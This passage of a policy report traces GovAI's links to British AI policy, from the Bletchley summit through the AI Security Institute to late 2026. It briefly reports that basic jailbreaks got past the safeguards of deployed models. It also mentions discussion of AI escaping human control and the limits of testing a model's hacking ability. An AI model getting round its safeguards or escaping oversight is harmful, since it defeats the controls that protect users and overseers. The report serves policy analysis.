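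CLTR worried that the summit would by default be a conversation between company chiefs and national leaders. It wanted independent experts to take part in the preparations too, since it expected the participants to reach many agreements before the event. CLTR said it was talking to several teams in DSIT and running workshops on foundation models with RAND Europe and the government's Office for AI. By CLTR's own account, then, its workshops had a government partner, unlike GovAI's workshop.

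The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), published six days after the government's objectives, included a draft declaration. The institute wanted countries to meet every six months, require independent audits before companies released potentially dangerous models, monitor large concentrations of computing power and design a new global agency. It advised the government to invite China, ask companies for their safety plans in advance and keep autonomous weapons off the agenda.

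Several of these things happened. China attended, companies published their safety policies shortly before the summit, and the next meeting took place in South Korea in May 2024, the month the institute had suggested. The institute had also proposed Bengio as a speaker, and he went on to chair the scientific report. By a simple count, about as many of the institute's proposals matched what happened as GovAI's did, and its advice on the timing of the next summit was closer. Few people would conclude from this that the institute planned the summit, especially as the government ignored its demands for binding law.

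The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed more fundamentally. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) argued that AI safety should cover four types of harm: accidents, misuse, harm in making AI (such as poor working conditions), and harm to society's structures (such as too much power in a few companies). They also asked for a larger role for the people AI affects most, and for laws with strong penalties to follow any voluntary agreement.

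These groups had ties to one another. The Future of Life Institute recommended 12 experts to help with the preparations, including Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, whom it listed under GovAI, as well as Trager and Allan Dafoe. For the design of a global agency, it pointed to a paper by Trager and colleagues that GovAI lists among its publications. Jess Whittlestone of CLTR had co-written a post for GovAI's blog proposing that British officials collect information about foundation models. An idea that officials took from one of the other groups might therefore have started at GovAI, and an idea they took from GovAI might have started at one of the others.

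The groups largely agreed on binding rules, but the government did not follow their advice. CLTR, the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute all asked for legal requirements, and the GovAI post mentioned licences as something Britain could present. The roundtable that Donelan chaired concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Six days later, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included no AI bill. After the summit, Fran Bennett, the Ada Lovelace Institute's interim director, repeated that effective governance "must be backed by legislation", as PoliticsHome (2024) reported.

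The government accepted advice that suited its existing approach, such as holding more summits, and passed over advice that would have bound companies by law. It might have made the same choices without advice from any of the groups.

### The dispute over scope and guests

Davies and Birtwistle made the clearest case against the summit's narrow focus. They warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks would leave out every AI system then in use, including some already causing harm. They also argued that risk depends on where people use a system as well as on how capable it is, since a fairly simple model can do serious damage if an employer uses it to reject job applicants unfairly. They considered "frontier" a poor target for regulation because the frontier kept moving and nobody had an agreed way to decide which models were at it.

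Others objected to the guest list. According to the news site NEN, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, speaking up for the communities and workers most affected by AI, signed an open letter to Sunak that called the summit a "missed opportunity" dominated by big technology companies. Computer Weekly reported that on the first day the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen asked for more participants, including more from poorer countries. GovAI had published a post that year on the case for including those countries, so not all of its researchers wanted a small group.

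The organisers replied that the summit needed a narrow subject to be useful. The UK government said that misinformation, bias and job losses were better dealt with through other international bodies and national policies, and that it did not mean to play down these problems. It wanted a small, focused discussion at Bletchley and invited everyone else to contribute beforehand. By its count, it held 24 events, some with partners such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. It did not say which decisions changed as a result.

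Clifford and Mian answered the critics again at the hearing. Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks because he expected powerful new models within a year. He pointed out that the Taskforce had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian said that commentators had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about human survival. He added that the civil society guests came from both sides.

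The guest list partly supports him. It included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, all better known for work on present harms than on extinction. But it included no trade union, so the open letter's criticism about workers had some merit. It also listed about 40 companies and industry bodies, almost as many as the universities, research institutes and campaign groups combined. The group was much smaller on the second day, when nine developers agreed to let governments test their models.

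The discussions were broader and less alarmist than critics had feared. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who chaired the roundtable on society, concluded that AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The roundtable on loss of control found that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control, though nobody could rule it out. Still, only one of the four roundtables on risk was mainly about social harm, and Clifford acknowledged that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk".

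Outside observers were fairly positive about the choice. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the British think tank the Institute for Government, Gill judged that the summit had achieved its aims, "albeit narrow ones", and that the results were near the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found broad agreement, with a few notable exceptions, that the subjects belonged on the agenda.

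The case for a narrow summit depended on the government dealing with other harms elsewhere, and the MPs were not convinced that it was. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, noted that the United States was giving its agencies detailed instructions on matters such as policing, immigration and housing, while Britain relied on existing regulators. Mian replied that the department had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop faked videos from disrupting an election. Mian said he did not have the answer, and that the government would address the question in its response to the consultation on its March white paper.

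## From Bletchley to 2026: the AI Safety Institute and GovAI's alumni

GovAI's ties with the British government became closer and easier to document after the Bletchley summit. In 2024 GovAI published research with the AI Safety Institute (AISI), ran a conference with it and lent it staff. Jade Leung, who had led GovAI's research and partnerships, became the institute's chief technology officer that year and later the prime minister's adviser on AI.

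### Jade Leung's posts in government

By May 2024, six months after its launch, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). It had tested one frontier model before release. It had also tested models already on the market and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could get past their safeguards. It published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

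In the same report, Ian Hogarth announced Leung's promotion to chief technology officer. She jointly led the institute's research with three directors: Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal.

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, prime minister since 2024, chose her to replace Matt Clifford as his AI adviser. She reported to Starmer and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

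She no longer holds either post. On 23 September 2026, two months after Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer, the government announced that she would leave both at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), also named her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, both advisory roles that she was to combine with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. A month later Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian.

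The Cabinet Office credited Leung with "a leading role in establishing the AI Security Institute" and with helping to build its technical research. Farewell tributes tend to be generous, but this one is much more specific than Hogarth's praise of her in early 2024, and it is good evidence that a former GovAI researcher shaped the institute. It is weaker evidence of GovAI's own influence, because the Cabinet Office did not mention GovAI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also thanked her for work that had little to do with GovAI's research, such as an AI deal with Ukraine and the AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

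### Joint work on safety cases

A safety case is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in other dangerous industries already write them. In 2024, GovAI researchers including Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung published "Safety Cases for Frontier AI", which explained how AI developers could produce safety cases and what still had to happen before decisions could rely heavily on them.

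GovAI also worked with AISI on an example safety case, which it called a "cyber inability argument". In this kind of case, a developer argues that its model is safe to release because the model is not good enough at hacking to significantly increase the risk of attacks. The developer would have to work out which attacks matter, test the model on similar tasks, and show that it fails even when skilled testers try to get its best performance.

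Each step can go wrong. The developer may overlook a kind of attack, choose tasks that are a poor guide to real ones, or test the model less skilfully than a criminal would use it. The argument also stops working once models become good at hacking. In November 2026 Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested AI tools had enabled it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A developer whose model can help with such attacks would have to argue instead that its safeguards work, which is difficult if users can get round them with basic jailbreaks.

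The safety-case papers are better evidence of a working relationship than anything from 2023, because the research is public and AISI took part in it. But the papers do not show that AISI changed how it tests models, and Britain has no law requiring AI developers to write safety cases.

GovAI and AISI also worked together on the promises companies made at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set out how much risk they will accept from a model and how they will stay below that limit. In November GovAI and AISI held a conference on these frameworks for about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society, with presentations on 51 papers.

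By then GovAI researchers had both designed a rubric for grading the companies' frameworks and given some of the companies feedback on them. This was probably useful, since few people understood the subject, but it makes the origin of ideas harder to trace. If a company's framework resembles the government's advice, both may have drawn on GovAI, or GovAI may have learned the idea from one of them.

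### The international scientific report

GovAI researchers have also worked on the scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that governments backed at Bletchley. It summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them, and notes where scientists disagree. Its writers can therefore affect how governments understand the problem, but have less say over how governments respond.

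The AI Security Institute provided the secretariat for the first edition, and an interim version came out in May 2024. GovAI says it lent staff to both DSIT and AISI that year, so its research scholar Ben Clifford may have been on loan when he worked as the report's project manager.

Another GovAI research scholar, Claire Dennis, "led" the report, according to the *Alumni outcomes* page of the ERA Fellowship, a training programme she had attended. She and Clifford may have managed it at different times. Since Bengio chaired it, "led" probably means that she ran the project but did not decide its conclusions.

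GovAI's contribution to the text is clearer. GovAI lists Ben Garfinkel and Sam Manning among the writers of the full report, published in 2025, and Manning also contributed to an update later that year. Stephen Clare, a former research manager at GovAI, is the lead writer of the next edition, according to GovAI. GovAI's people have moved from managing the report to writing it.

### People moving between GovAI and government

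In its annual reports, GovAI lists DSIT among the places its 2024 fellows went on to work, and AISI among the destinations of both its fellows and its research scholars in 2025. It does not name these people or say how many of its alumni work in government. GovAI says about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but this includes jobs at companies and think tanks. It has built a database of its alumni's careers, so it could probably count those in government.

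Even a count would not show how much GovAI had contributed. In a survey of alumni, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their impact by 50%, according to GovAI. These are guesses by people it had helped. GovAI also chooses its fellows from a large pool, with 18,000 applications in 2025, so many of them would probably have found good jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who only just missed a place would be more informative.

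GovAI has also kept lending staff to the government. It says its staff loans to outside bodies, including DSIT, increased in both 2024 and 2025. As in 2023, it does not name the staff or describe their work.

Some people have moved from government to GovAI. Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong, before taking a winter fellowship at GovAI. He studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a page from IAPS, the think tank he joined next.

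Several people from the 2023 Taskforce have since worked with GovAI. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been DSIT's only frontier AI researcher, and David Krueger, who had helped plan the Taskforce's research, co-wrote "Visibility into AI Agents" in 2024 with Anderljung and others from GovAI. The paper is about how governments and companies could find out who is using AI agents (systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision) and for what. For example, agents could carry identifiers or keep logs of their actions. Rajkumar worked on a second paper about agents with GovAI in January 2025. In April 2025, Saffron Huang, one of the Taskforce's two named secondees, published an essay with Manning on how to share the wealth that AI creates.

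None of the three had a known history at GovAI when the Taskforce took them on, so these later papers cannot explain how they got their posts. Their work on British AI policy may instead have brought them into contact with GovAI.

Henry de Zoete's case is different because he worked with GovAI researchers between two government jobs. He had been Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, and in January 2025 he and researchers from Oxford and GovAI wrote about the future of the AI summits. By November 2026 he was one of AISI's directors, and he signed the institute's public letter to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He had dealt with these questions in Downing Street before he wrote about them with GovAI, so he may have influenced GovAI's thinking at least as much as it influenced his.

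In November 2025 GovAI held an event in London on the two years since Bletchley. Leung and Narayan, then a junior minister, spoke. De Zoete joined a panel with Rajkumar, who by then worked at Anthropic, and Marc Warner, the head of Faculty, a Taskforce partner company. GovAI could now bring together many of the people behind the 2023 programme, which is a sign of its standing but not evidence that any of them had taken its advice.

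### GovAI since 2024

When GovAI separated from Effective Ventures in 2024, its advisory board became a formal board of directors. Allan Dafoe left at that point, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked for GovAI's largest funder. Dafoe's departure dealt with the conflict of interest that a critic had raised in 2021 over his job at DeepMind. The board invited Jeffrey Ding, who had studied China's AI strategy for GovAI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, to replace them.

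GovAI still lists Dafoe as an affiliate, along with three other people who work at Google DeepMind, though affiliates do not run the organisation.

GovAI's spending roughly tripled in two years. The table uses figures from its annual reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $3.9 million | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
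| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 74 or 81 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

GovAI puts the number of its 2025 fellows at 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The higher figure fits the growth rates elsewhere in the report. By late 2026 GovAI listed 60 people on its team, including visiting researchers and support staff.

GovAI's funding still came largely from the same kind of donor. For 2025 it listed Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders, along with small donors on giving websites. Longview's AI programme director, Michael Aird, is also a GovAI affiliate. A year earlier, GovAI had acknowledged that it relied on a small number of donors and said it would hire a professional fundraiser to find others.

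In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London to be closer to policymakers and to have more people to recruit from. GovAI says its 2027 summer fellowship will run there from June to August.

Although it moved closer to Whitehall, GovAI has been turning towards the United States. It held its first fellowship in Washington in the autumn of 2025 and planned an office there. Its main research programmes for 2026 included one on American policy but none on British policy, though it still intended to advise British officials.

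"From Turing to Tomorrow", a 2025 report by Oliver Ritchie, Anderljung and Tom Rachman, traces the history of British AI policy and makes GovAI's most ambitious recent proposal for Britain, a flexible regulator for the development of advanced AI. The regulator would work from general principles, which leave companies more freedom over how to comply than detailed rules do. The government had been preparing legislation on frontier AI, and GovAI had held a workshop on the legislation with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in October 2024. But Britain still had no such regulator in December 2026.

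### British policy in December 2026

Burnham reorganised AI policy as soon as he took office. In July 2026 he abolished DSIT, and Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). The government then set up a new AI Taskforce, chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. It put the Taskforce and AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

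The 2026 Taskforce is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce. Its main job is to use AI to improve public services and the economy, which is what ministers first intended the 2023 Taskforce to do. Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce, now leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He had no known tie to GovAI in 2023.

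AISI still advises on safety and tests models. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful systems, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. It relies on companies to cooperate with its tests, so it has reason to avoid antagonising them while politicians debate whether to regulate them.

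On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He said that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
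- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The government had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. He announced no bill to regulate AI developers, although the government will pass one on cyber security.

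Loss of control was one of the two main subjects at Bletchley, and Burnham has made it central to British policy again. He attributed his concern to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention GovAI.

Parts of the compact resemble GovAI's work. Experts in its 2023 survey supported outside audits, and in 2025 GovAI researchers studied how third parties could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. But by then many other organisations had also asked for independent checks and prompt incident reporting, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the government took the ideas from GovAI.

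The closest links are through people. Leung advises the AI Taskforce and is AISI's vice-chair, and GovAI alumni have joined the institute's staff, but no published document shows what any of them contributed to the compact. Better evidence may come when AISI publishes details of new international standards, due before the next G20 meeting in Miami. AISI could cite its work with GovAI on safety cases, or the standard GovAI helped write for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities.
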